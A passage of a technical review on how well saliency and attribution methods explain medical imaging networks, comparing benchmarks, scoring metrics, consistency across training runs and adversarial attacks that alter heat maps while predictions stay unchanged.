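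*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) also measured how closely radiologists' outlines match each other, as a benchmark for the saliency maps. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten findings on films from CheXpert, a large public collection, and a separate group of three outlined the same findings. The study tested seven saliency methods, combining the outputs of 30 networks for each. It compared the maps with the reference outlines only on films where the model had found the disease, so that a wrong diagnosis would not lower a map's score.

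Grad-CAM generally did best, but across the ten findings its IoU averaged 26.6% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% below. The gap varied widely between findings. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). Consolidation often has vague edges, so perhaps two radiologists outline it quite differently and the smooth area Grad-CAM highlights falls somewhere in between. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes, as expected from its coarse grid. A hospital that runs a single network should also expect worse results than these, because single networks had a lower IoU than the combined ones for all ten findings.

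IoU and hit rate can give conflicting results for the same X-ray. Saporta and colleagues show a map of a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) that has an IoU of only 0.078, but its hottest pixel is inside the outline. A developer could present this map as a success or a failure by reporting only one of the two measures.

Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied the same four criteria to six methods on X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder. Three musculoskeletal radiologists agreed on boxes around fractures, metal implants, arthritis and other abnormalities. AUPRC ranged from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI, compared with 0.816 for the average radiologist, and again no method met all four criteria. Integrated Gradients and XRAI did pass the randomisation test, which they had failed on both sets of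 chest films, so a developer can't assume that a method that passed on someone else's data will pass on their own.

### What a miss means

The networks in Saporta and colleagues' study detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well. Their AUROC, which measures how well a model separates films with and without a finding, was 0.969 out of 1. But the highest-scoring pixel in Grad-CAM's heatmap fell on a device in only 35.7% of cases, and the IoU was 0.163.

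The low IoU alone would not be surprising, because a network may need only a few centimetres of a wire to recognise it, and an accurate map would leave the rest unmarked. This does not explain the low hit rate. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may place the peak beside a thin tube instead of on it, or the network may infer the device from something else, such as signs that the patient is in intensive care. In the second case, the map is accurate and the miss reveals a shortcut. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the model or the explanation method is responsible.

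Arun and colleagues describe similar cases. Doctors often drain a pneumothorax through a chest tube, so a tube on the X-ray is good evidence of one, but much of the tube may lie outside the outline of the pneumothorax. Low lung volumes and the look of a portable X-ray suggest that the patient is in hospital, which makes pneumonia more likely, but a box around an opacity won't contain these cues. A faithful map of a model that uses such cues would score poorly.

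A hit can mislead in the same way, since a false map that highlights the opacity gets a perfect score even if the model relies on the metal token. Comparing maps with outlines is a form of expert review in which the expert's opinion is recorded in advance. It takes less work to repeat and is less subjective than asking a radiologist to grade each map, but it still measures plausibility.

*Clinical Explainability Failure (CEF) & Explainability Failure Ratio (EFR)* (2022) proposes counting explainability failures, cases in which an algorithm's label is right but its heat map or box does not adequately explain it. The ratio is the share of such failures among correct classifications. Of two algorithms that detect consolidation on chest X-rays, the one with lower sensitivity had the lower ratio. The paper concludes that the usual accuracy statistics are not enough to show that a model is trustworthy.

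A less sensitive algorithm may have a lower ratio of bad maps to detections because it finds only the large, obvious consolidations, which are also the easiest to locate. Suppose that, out of 100 consolidations, algorithm A detects 90 and has 18 bad maps (20%), while algorithm B detects 70 and has 7 bad maps (10%). B has the better ratio, but A gives 72 patients both the right label and an acceptable map, compared with 63 for B. Developers should therefore report the ratio alongside sensitivity. The ratio also does not separate false maps from shortcuts, though a hospital would want to investigate both.

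### Building a task around a known region

For some predictions, such as a person's age from a brain scan, no radiologist can mark the pixels that should determine the answer. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained networks to make this prediction, then compared the explanation maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis with those for similar healthy people. In the layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM maps, the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that enlarge in this disease, contributed more to the age estimate in patients than in healthy people, but in the SmoothGrad maps they contributed less. These results have opposite implications for how the model treats the disease.

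To test which explanation methods are reliable, Siegel and colleagues changed what the networks had to predict and left the scans unaltered. They used about 45,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, a British research database that also holds automatic measurements of each brain, such as the volume of the left hippocampus. Brain structures vary together, so a network might estimate this volume from the ventricles rather than from the hippocampus itself.

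They therefore removed the shared variation. For a given measurement $y$, they took a large set of other measurements from the same brains, leaving out any that concerned the target structure, and condensed it into components $p_1, \ldots, p_k$ that capture how the whole brain varies. They fitted a regression of $y$ on these components and kept what was left over as the new target:

$$\tilde{y} = y - (\beta_0 + \beta_1 p_1 + \ldots + \beta_k p_k)$$

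Someone whose hippocampus is large only because the whole brain is large gets a $\tilde{y}$ near zero. Siegel and colleagues chose the number of components by eye, looking for the number that concentrated the correlation between the target and the scan in the right region. It ranged from 15 for the brain stem to 425 for one area of cortex.

They then checked the location by training new networks on scans with the target region blanked out. For nine of the ten targets, $R^2$, the share of variation that the network explains, fell from between 0.27 and 0.88 with the region visible to between 0.00 and 0.04. For the brain stem, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31, so a good part of the signal lies outside the region. Retraining is less of a problem here than in ROAR, because if no new network can find a signal outside the region, the original network probably couldn't either.

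These ten targets are the first of four stages. In the second, Siegel and colleagues invented two diseases, each defined by a high value of one corrected measurement and a low value of another. The networks diagnosed them with accuracies of 0.83 and 0.80. About three-quarters of the people were healthy controls, so calling everyone healthy would score about 0.75. If the two measurements are independent, as the patient numbers suggest, a network that used only one of the regions could not do much better than that, so these networks must have used both, and a correct map should show both.

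The third stage is closer to clinical work. The network predicts the total volume of white matter lesions, bright spots that are associated with stroke and dementia, and a separate program outlines each person's lesions. In the fourth stage, the network estimates age. Here Siegel and colleagues could only compare the highest-ranked regions with 17 that a meta-analysis had linked to ageing, which they call a plausibility check, not ground truth.

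### What the scores showed

Their main score is relevance mass accuracy (RMA), the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the known region $M$:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} |a_i|}{\sum_{i} |a_i|}$$

A map with 60 units of attribution inside the region and 40 outside has an RMA of 0.6. A map that spread its attribution evenly over the brain would have an RMA equal to the region's share of the brain's volume, which is well under 1% for a small structure.

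SmoothGrad had high RMA throughout, while LRP and Grad-CAM did poorly. Two simpler rates show how they failed. The true positive rate is the share of cases in which the target was among the map's three most highlighted regions. The false positive rate is the share in which the map strongly highlighted something more than 2 cm from the target.

| Target | True positives, Grad-CAM | True positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP (four variants) | False positives, SmoothGrad |
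|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 |
| Putamen, intensity | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 |
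| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |

Grad-CAM's success varied widely between brain regions. It found the pallidum in 71% of cases and the putamen, which lies beside it, in none. Siegel and colleagues also ran it on earlier layers of the network, which have a finer grid. That raised the rate for the pallidum to 90% but left the putamen at 28% at best, so coarse resolution can't be the only problem. They suspect that Grad-CAM suits objects that a network recognizes by combining simpler parts, as it might combine ears and fur to recognize a dog, whereas a white matter lesion is just a patch of unusually bright voxels (three-dimensional pixels).

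LRP failed in a different way, producing maps that often spread far beyond the target. Siegel and colleagues think it tends to highlight high-contrast areas, such as the edges of the ventricles and the brain stem. When the target was the thickness of the short insular gyrus, at least 86% of the maps from every LRP variant contained a false positive. A researcher could easily mistake such a map for evidence of a disease that affects the whole brain.

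### When the right answer lies partly outside the region

Siegel and colleagues argue that any attribution outside the target must be an error of the explanation method, but this does not quite follow from the blanking test. Let the volume of the hippocampus be $h = g + r$, where $g$ is the part shared with the rest of the brain, $r$ is the local part, and the two are independent and have equal variance. A network can compute the corrected target, $r$, exactly by measuring $h$ in the hippocampus and subtracting $g$, measured elsewhere.

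Blanking out the hippocampus leaves only $g$, which is unrelated to $r$, so the $R^2$ falls to zero, as it did in the study. But the network was using $g$, and without it could have explained only half of the variation. A true gradient map gives the two measurements weights of $1$ and $-1$, so its RMA is only 0.5. Statisticians call $g$ a suppressor variable, and it plays the same role as the 12 uninformative features in the ROAR example from Hooker and colleagues.

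Siegel and colleagues recognise that their correction creates suppressor variables, but argue that medical explanations should favour regions directly related to the target. This is a preference about what to display, which clinicians might well share, but a method that hides $g$ is less faithful to the network.

 

Suppressor variables probably do not explain why LRP highlighted areas so far from the target, because SmoothGrad rarely did so when explaining the same networks. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each voxel's gradient by its value and is equivalent to the most basic LRP rule, also performed well. The problem therefore seems to come from the more elaborate LRP rules, which developers chose partly because they outlined objects in photographs cleanly.

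### The reversed ranking on photographs

To test this idea, Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on 7,769 photographs from ImageNet, using outlines of the main object as ground truth. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM reaching high RMA and SmoothGrad doing comparatively poorly. Results on photographs would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a method for brain scans.

The cause of the reversal is less certain than the reversal itself. Nobody had checked that the photograph network used only the object, so a faithful map could lose points for highlighting background that the network did use. Another possible cause is that most of the brain networks predicted a quantity, while the photograph network chose a category. Siegel and colleagues suggest that some LRP rules fail on quantities because the rules give too little weight to evidence that lowers the output. However,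 LRP and Grad-CAM also did poorly on the invented diseases, which are categories, and this is some evidence that predicting a quantity is not the only cause.

SmoothGrad did well on brain images but was among the weakest methods in the X-ray studies. Processing may explain part of the difference. Siegel and colleagues blurred each brain map slightly and kept only the top 1% of values, which removes speckle that would lower a pixel-by-pixel score. The X-ray networks may also have used evidence outside the outlines, in which case SmoothGrad scored lower for correctly highlighting that evidence.

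### From constructed tasks to diagnosis

A constructed task tests an explanation method on networks built for that task, and a diagnostic network may behave differently. Real disease often leaves several signs that carry the same information, while the correction removes that overlap. The scans came from one type of scanner under a standard protocol, so the networks had little opportunity to learn the differences between hospitals that misled the pneumonia models of Zech and colleagues. However, the pattern held in tasks ranging from single regions to real lesions, and again with a second network design, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one task.

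Grad-CAM also performed poorly on a diagnostic task. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional network without knowing which method had made them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. These ratings cannot rule out that the network relied on a shortcut rather than the lesion, but together with the constructed tasks they make Grad-CAM a poor default for three-dimensional scans. Before trusting any map of a hospital network's diagnoses, a developer could reduce the remaining uncertainty by training the same network design on a constructed target, using the hospital's own scans.

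The two approaches need very different amounts of human work. Saporta and colleagues needed five radiologists to draw the reference and benchmark outlines. Others can reuse such outlines, as *MedicalPatchNet* did to score a new chest X-ray model, but only for the same images and findings. The Explainability Failure Ratio needs either existing annotations or someone to judge each map.

Siegel and colleagues needed no new drawings, because a brain atlas and automatic software supplied the regions. The main human judgement was how many components to use for each of the ten targets. The localisation check required computing time instead of annotation. Each network took about two days to train, so training with and without the region blanked out for all ten targets would occupy one graphics processor for about 40 days. The approach also depends on tens of thousands of scans with reliable automatic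 measurements, so a hospital that wanted to test explanations of skin photographs would first have to find something comparable to measure.

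## Do automatic scores agree with each other and with clinical evidence?

A hospital that has neither outlines nor a constructed task for its own images has to choose an explanation method by automatic scores. This is reasonable if the scores rank the methods similarly, or if at least one score agrees with something clinicians can verify. Recent benchmarks found that the scores often conflict. In a large study of brain scans, one score agreed with clinical evidence, but a map made without using the model can get a perfect score on that measure.

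### Faithful but unstable

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 attribution methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical collections from MedMNIST, whose small, standardised images include CT slices, retinal scans and breast ultrasound. The study applied the methods to ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a transformer, which relates every patch of an image to every other patch; and CLIP, a transformer trained by matching images to captions.

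Kowsar and colleagues ranked the methods on six scores and averaged each method's ranks. Four of the scores were insertion, deletion, infidelity and maximum sensitivity. The other two, PIC and AIC, start from a blurred image and restore the regions that the map ranks highest. PIC measures how much of the model's original confidence returns, and AIC measures whether the model gets the class right.

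A developer who chose an explanation method by infidelity or sensitivity alone could pick the one that does worst on the other score. On photographs with ResNet-50, SmoothGrad had the best infidelity (0.075) but the worst sensitivity (0.773), and occlusion had the best sensitivity (0.000) but the worst infidelity (0.090).

The infidelity results in this comparison are questionable because infidelity depends on the original size of a map's scores, and the benchmark rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. In the earlier four-patch example, rescaling would change patch A's score from 0.40 to 1, so the map would imply that hiding A causes a drop of 1.00 when the actual drop is 0.40. This might partly explain why infidelity hardly differed between methods. But rescaling doesn't affect insertion, and the conflict remains there, with SmoothGrad ranking second of 11 methods and occlusion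 ninth.

Occlusion's perfect stability, a sensitivity of exactly zero across 5,000 photographs, is also hard to believe and may well be an artefact of the calculation. Kowsar and colleagues attribute it to the sliding window's fixed, deterministic grid, but plain gradients are deterministic too, and their sensitivity was 0.477. The same occlusion procedure had a sensitivity of 0.467 on ViT-Base and 0.494 on CLIP.

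The best method also changed with the network. Across all the collections, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 but second to last on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM came first. Occlusion came first on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the difference between ViT-Base and CLIP to training, arguing that the two share a design. However, the ViT-Base version they list for photographs cuts the image into 16-pixel patches, while the CLIP version uses 32-pixel patches, so design may also matter.

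### How far did Grad-CAM fall on CT?

With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank of the 11 methods on photographs (2.67) and the worst on the CT collections (7.78). This suggests that results on photographs are a poor basis for choosing a method for medical images, although the size of the drop is doubtful.

The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* lists the raw scores. By those scores, Grad-CAM ranks first on photographs for insertion, PIC and AIC, third for infidelity, tenth for sensitivity and last for deletion. These ranks average 4.50, not 2.67. The PIC and AIC columns are also identical in every row of the ResNet-50 results, although the two metrics should measure different things, so the average counts one set of numbers twice.

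On CT, Grad-CAM's PIC was 0.500 with almost no variation between images. PIC was also constant at 0.500 on two other collections, of tissue and retinal images. According to the supplement, it fails on those collections because the network put every image in one class. PIC may also have failed for Grad-CAM on CT. The averages below, except those in the first row, come from the raw scores.

| How the ranks are combined | Grad-CAM, photographs | Grad-CAM, CT |
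|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.67 | 7.78 |
| All six columns | 4.50 | 8.11 |
| Duplicate column counted once | 5.20 | 7.93 |
| PIC and AIC left out | 6.25 | 7.67 |

Grad-CAM does worse on CT in every row, but a drop of 1.4 places is much weaker evidence than a drop of 5.1. The CT task was also very different from finding a tumour, since it was to name the organ in a small, enlarged picture. Still, Grad-CAM also did badly in Siegel and colleagues' tests on brain scans with known targets. Together, the benchmark and those tests are a reason to check the method on a hospital's own kind of image before using it.

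### What an average rank hides

Among 11 methods, one that ranks first on one score and last on another has the same average rank as one that ranks sixth on both. Someone choosing by average rank would see no difference between them, even though the first may be useless for a task that needs the property on which it ranked last.

Scores often conflict even when they are meant to measure the same property. Klein, Lüth and colleagues built the LATEC benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), applying 17 explanation methods and 20 scores to photographs, retinal scans, three-dimensional medical images and other data. For each method, they tested whether its ranks varied significantly less across scores than random ranks would. On two-dimensional images, the ranks met this test in only 44% of cases for faithfulness and 40% for stability. For Integrated Gradients, the figures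 were 33% and 11%.

On half a dozen stability scores, this test can easily miss moderate agreement, so failing it doesn't prove that the ranks were random. But it does mean that two developers who report different faithfulness scores may get quite different rankings. Klein and colleagues found similar amounts of disagreement across architectures and datasets, so changing the network is unlikely to remove the problem.

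They recommend taking each method's median on each score over all the models and datasets, ranking the methods by that median, and only then looking across scores. Ranking prevents a score with large numbers from dominating the average, but it discards how much the methods differ. In Kowsar and colleagues' results, the gap of 0.015 between the best and worst infidelity counts as much as the gap of 0.773 between the best and worst sensitivity.

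### Thirteen methods on head and neck cancer

In *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) applied the LATEC approach to a single clinical task. They trained and tested a network that predicts how long a patient will live without the cancer returning, using CT and PET scans from 651 patients, 163 of them in the test set. The network's concordance index was 0.66, meaning it ordered about two-thirds of comparable pairs of patients correctly, compared with half for guessing. They then ranked 13 explanation methods on 24 scores of faithfulness, stability, plausibility and complexity. A less complex map concentrates its attribution in fewer places.

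Integrated Gradients ranked near the top for faithfulness (average rank 4.7) and last for stability (10.4). DeepLIFT, which also explains a prediction relative to a baseline, had a similar profile. Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, had nearly the opposite profile.

The last two columns below combine the published averages. One weights every score equally, and the other uses only faithfulness and stability, weighted equally.

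| | Faithfulness (10 scores) | Stability (5) | Complexity (3) | Plausibility (6) | All 24 scores | Faithfulness and stability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4.7 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Expected Gradients | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.7 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |

Integrated Gradients ranks second of the 13 methods across all 24 scores, just behind DeepLIFT. When the same maps are ranked on faithfulness and stability alone, it comes twelfth and Grad-CAM comes first. It ranks high overall mainly because the benchmark happened to include ten scores for faithfulness, only five for stability, and nine for other properties on which it does well.

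Ma and colleagues avoid this by reporting the four properties separately. They prefer methods that do well on both faithfulness and plausibility, so they favour Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. There are reasons to doubt both this criterion and the choice of methods.

The faithfulness scores disagreed badly. The ranks of Integrated Gradients on the ten scores had a standard deviation of 4.1, compared with about 3.7 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 13. Ten of the 13 methods had average ranks between 4.5 and 6.1, so the order among them could easily change with a different choice of scores. There were probably also many ties, because the faithfulness ranks of the 13 methods average only 5.9. Without ties they would average 7, as the ranks for the other three properties do.

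The plausibility scores measured how well a map matched the tumour's outline, but that outline was part of the network's input. Ma and colleagues averaged the CT scan, the PET scan and the tumour mask into a single image, which brightened every voxel inside the tumour. If the baseline was zero, Integrated Gradients gives bright voxels larger attributions for the same gradient, so its map tends to highlight the tumour. Input × Gradient, which came second for plausibility, has the same tendency. A clinician who saw these maps might conclude that the network had found the tumour by itself.

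Other benchmarks don't settle which method to use. Expected Gradients was the best method overall in LATEC, but in the cancer study it did well mainly on stability. *XIME3D* (2026), which evaluated more than 300 configurations on three-dimensional medical images, found that Integrated Gradients gave some of the most consistent explanations and that SmoothGrad was less sensitive to the model's behaviour. But Siegel and colleagues found SmoothGrad the most reliable on brain scans, and the pattern held when they repeated the analysis with DenseNet-121, which belongs to the same family of networks as the one in the cancer study. Each ranking may be right for its own data and scores, but then a developer using different data or scores can't rely on it.

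### A score that tracked clinical evidence

Even when automatic scores conflict, one of them can still be right. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), published in *Medical Image Analysis*, tested seven scores to find one that could stand in for clinical relevance. The tests covered eight attribution methods, two prediction tasks and several network designs, using brain MRI from UK Biobank and from ADNI, a large research collection on Alzheimer's disease.

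The study compared the seven scores with three kinds of clinical evidence: voxel-based morphometry, which measures point by point how brain tissue differs between people; the association of regional brain volumes with what the network predicted; and radiologists' judgement. Many widely used scores correlated negligibly with this evidence. The network's architecture also often affected them significantly, so a difference between two scores might reflect the networks rather than the explanations.

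Only one score did well throughout. The study calls it Robustness and defines it as the stability of explanations across random training initialisations, or in other words, consistency across training runs. Suppose that a developer trains $K$ networks alike from different random starts. If $A_i(x)$ is the map from network $i$ for image $x$, and $s$ is a measure of similarity between two maps, a simple version of the score is the average over all pairs:

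$$C(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} s\big(A_i(x), A_j(x)\big)$$

This test compares maps of the same image from different networks, whereas an adversarial robustness test changes the image and keeps the network fixed. A method can do perfectly on one and fail the other. If every training run produced the network from the earlier two-lung example, the gradient maps would agree perfectly, yet a small change to the film would still move the highlight to the other lung. Conversely, if one network relies on the opacity and another on the metal token, their maps will disagree even if no small perturbation can alter either map.

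Papers use the word "consistency" for different properties. *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (2024), a review, uses it for agreement between networks with different starting weights. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, uses it for agreement between explanations of similar inputs. If a vendor describes a product's explanations as consistent or robust, a hospital should therefore ask what the vendor varied in its tests.

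The choice of $s$ also matters. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, which studies text models, favors correlation with the mean explanation for comparing training runs, but notes that correlation does not capture absolute differences in relevance. If one run scores three words 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the correlation is perfect even though every score in the second run is half as large.

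### Why consistency could work as a proxy

A simple model of noise would account for the result. Suppose that each map is the sum of a pattern $S$ that all training runs share and noise $N_i$ that differs from run to run and is unrelated to anything else. The correlation between the maps of two runs is then

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

and the correlation of any one map with a clinical pattern $c$ is

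$$\mathrm{corr}(A_i, c) = \sqrt{R} \cdot \mathrm{corr}(S, c)$$

If $R$ is 0.25, no clinical pattern can have a correlation above 0.5 with a single map, however closely the shared part matches that pattern. If two methods have shared patterns that both correlate with morphometry at 0.6, but one has an $R$ of 0.81 and the other 0.25, their maps will correlate with morphometry at 0.54 and 0.30. If the eight methods differed mainly in how noisy they were, this alone would make the more consistent methods agree better with clinical evidence.

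So low consistency is a good reason to distrust a map, at least as a guide to disease. High consistency only removes that reason for distrust, since the pattern the maps share might still have nothing to do with the disease or the network.

### The map that only traces edges

An edge detector illustrates this gap. If a program presented the edges in a brain scan as a heat map, the map would be the same after every training run, so $C(x)$ would be at its maximum. Methods that depend on the network's weights cannot score higher, and most will score lower because training runs differ.

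The edge map could even do fairly well on the clinical comparison. The borders of the ventricles are among the sharpest edges in the scan, and morphometry is likely to find differences there because the ventricles enlarge with age and in Alzheimer's disease. A radiologist who expects to see the ventricles highlighted might also approve of the map. The map would then look consistent and clinically relevant, even though it contains no information about the network.

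In the chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, someone choosing a method by its consistency would have picked XRAI, which failed the randomisation test. That failure does not mean XRAI is an edge detector.

The counterexample is compatible with the correlation reported in *Medical Image Analysis*. The eight methods may include no edge detectors, and consistency may be a useful guide among real methods. But the counterexample limits what the correlation can support, because all three kinds of clinical evidence bear more on plausibility than on faithfulness. The study's title accurately calls the score a proxy for clinical relevance.

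Eight methods are also a small sample. If each method counts as one point, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and one unusual method can change the correlation a lot. Adding the edge detector as a ninth method would be an easy test of the score.

A developer can screen out the edge map by combining consistency with the randomisation test. Maps from several trained networks should be similar to each other but clearly different from those of a network with random weights. The edge map fails because it is identical for every network, trained or random. A program that turns the weights into random noise passes the randomisation test but fails on consistency.

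The combined test would still miss a shortcut that every network learns, such as relying on the metal tokens. It can also reject correct maps when the networks rely on different evidence.

Finding disagreement between runs is still useful, because it stops people from mistaking a quirk of one network for a medical discovery. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* examined how concepts such as irregular heartbeat timing related to a network's predictions about heart rhythm. It tested nine combinations of a concept and a depth inside the network, across five independently trained models. Three replicated, two were inconclusive, and four showed signs of changing direction, so a concept that raised the prediction in one model could lower it in another, even when the association in the first model was statistically significant.

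Few studies check whether explanations stay consistent across training runs. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review, found that 62 of 75 studies did not evaluate the robustness of their explanations, and it cites only two that varied the starting weights. For models that use tables of patient data, *Explainability in action* recommends treating robustness to small input changes as a stress test, not as a clinically validated ranking of methods. Consistency across training runs seems to call for the same caution until someone has tested it against faithfulness.

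The paper in *Medical Image Analysis* describes the score as computationally efficient, but the extra networks have to be trained first. Siegel and colleagues needed two days per network, so training five would occupy one graphics processor for ten days. A vendor can manage that, but a hospital that has bought a finished model usually cannot run the test because it has neither the training data nor the training code.

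## How can an explanation change while the image and the diagnosis stay the same?

A hospital usually runs many images through one trained network, and two copies of the same film can differ because of compression, scanner noise or tampering. Changes too small to see can move a heat map to another part of the film while the diagnosis stays the same. They can also flip the diagnosis and leave the heat map in place. Researchers disagree about whether the explanation method causes this.

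### How an attacker finds the change

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) credits Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) with first showing that a minor change to an image can greatly change its heat map. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) then showed that an attacker can choose what the new map looks like. The attacker tries to change the explanation as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same and the change to the image within a size limit.

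Repetto and colleagues attack the pixels that mattered most in the original map. If $P$ is the set of the $k$ pixels with the highest scores in the map of image $x$, the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} A_i(x') + \lambda\, L\big(x', f(x)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The first term is the average score that those pixels still receive. $L$ grows as the network becomes less confident in its original diagnosis $f(x)$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $L$.

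The program uses projected gradient descent, as attacks on the prediction do, but each step lowers this sum instead of raising the model's error. After 100 steps, it returns the image that damaged the map most while keeping the original diagnosis. Repetto and colleagues set $\epsilon = 2/255$, or two grey levels.

The diagnosis counts as unchanged here if the predicted class stays the same. An attack that lowered the pneumonia probability from 95% to 55% would still count as a success, although a clinician might treat the two results quite differently.

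A gradient map is already a derivative, so the attacker needs second derivatives to search for a change that alters it. In a network built from ReLUs, these are zero almost everywhere because the network consists of linear pieces. The attacker can get around this problem by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search and then testing the result on the real network.

A model's owner can also hide what the model does by training it to give misleading explanations without losing accuracy, as *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes.

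### Why two grey levels can be enough

A function of two inputs shows how the output can stay still while the gradient swings:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(100\, x_2)$$

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_2)$ has gradient $(1, \cos(100\,x_2))$. At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the two inputs look equally important. Moving $x_2$ to 0.0314 returns the output to its original value, but the gradient is now $(1, -1)$. On the way, the output never rises by more than 0.01. If $x_2$ were the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the move would be 8 grey levels out of 255. In a heat map that shows only positive scores, as Repetto and colleagues' maps do, the pixel would go from as bright as $x_1$ to blank.

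The cause is curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. If $g$ is the gradient at $x$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by about $g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ and the gradient by about $H\delta$. The attacker looks for a $\delta$ that changes the output little and the gradient a lot. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 numbers to adjust, so the attacker has many possible perturbations to search.

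Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. The inputs that share one output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. In the example, this surface is almost flat, with ripples only 0.01 high, but the gradient's direction turns by 90 degrees from one side of a ripple to the other.

### A chest film with a square in the corner

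In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran the attack in both directions on chest X-rays from CheXpert. They trained two networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, to detect atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. They explained the predictions with seven methods: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the image, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and XRAI. They used nearly all of the 191,229 radiographs mentioned in the abstract for training and validation, and the test set had 202.

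The sensitivity experiment was a search for perturbations that flipped the prediction but left the map unchanged. In the robustness experiment, the perturbations kept the prediction the same but pulled the map towards a square in the top right corner, where a chest X-ray shows little of interest. The ranges below cover all seven methods and both networks.

| | Sensitivity: prediction flipped, map held | Robustness: prediction held, map moved |
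|---|---|---|
| AUROC on original films | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AUROC on altered films | 0.01–0.05 | 0.88 |
| SSIM with the original map | 0.76–0.88 | 0.32–0.54 |
| SSIM with the corner square | not applicable | 0.65–0.94 |
| Prediction-saliency correlation | 0.02–0.26 | 0.01–0.13 |

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A value of 0.01 means that almost every altered film with a finding scored lower than the altered films without it. In one case, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, yet a radiologist would have seen little difference between the heat maps.

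Part of this may come from how software draws heat maps. If Integrated Gradients is applied to the probability, and the baseline's probability is near zero, completeness means that the total of its scores must have shrunk about 34-fold in that case. But if every score shrinks by the same factor and the software stretches each map over the full colour scale, the two pictures will be identical. Drawing all the maps on one fixed scale would expose this failure with no extra work.

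A gradient map that stays the same when the prediction changes is not necessarily wrong. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every input. The map correctly shows how strongly the score responds to each pixel, but not whether the score is high or low.

### What prediction-saliency correlation measures

To combine the two properties in one number, Zhang and colleagues proposed the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC). Let $p_i$ and $m_i$ be the prediction and map for film $i$, and $p'_i$ and $m'_i$ those for the altered film. Then

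$$\mathrm{PSC} = \mathrm{corr}_i\big(\mathrm{JS}(p_i, p'_i),\; \mathrm{JS}(m_i, m'_i)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. A PSC near 1 means that the films whose predictions changed most are also those whose maps changed most. Zhang and colleagues call anything above 0.5 a high correlation. They report maxima of 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness, although their tables go up to 0.26 and 0.13. The confidence intervals, 0.12 to 0.38 and 0 to 0.25, are so wide that the ranking of the seven methods means little.

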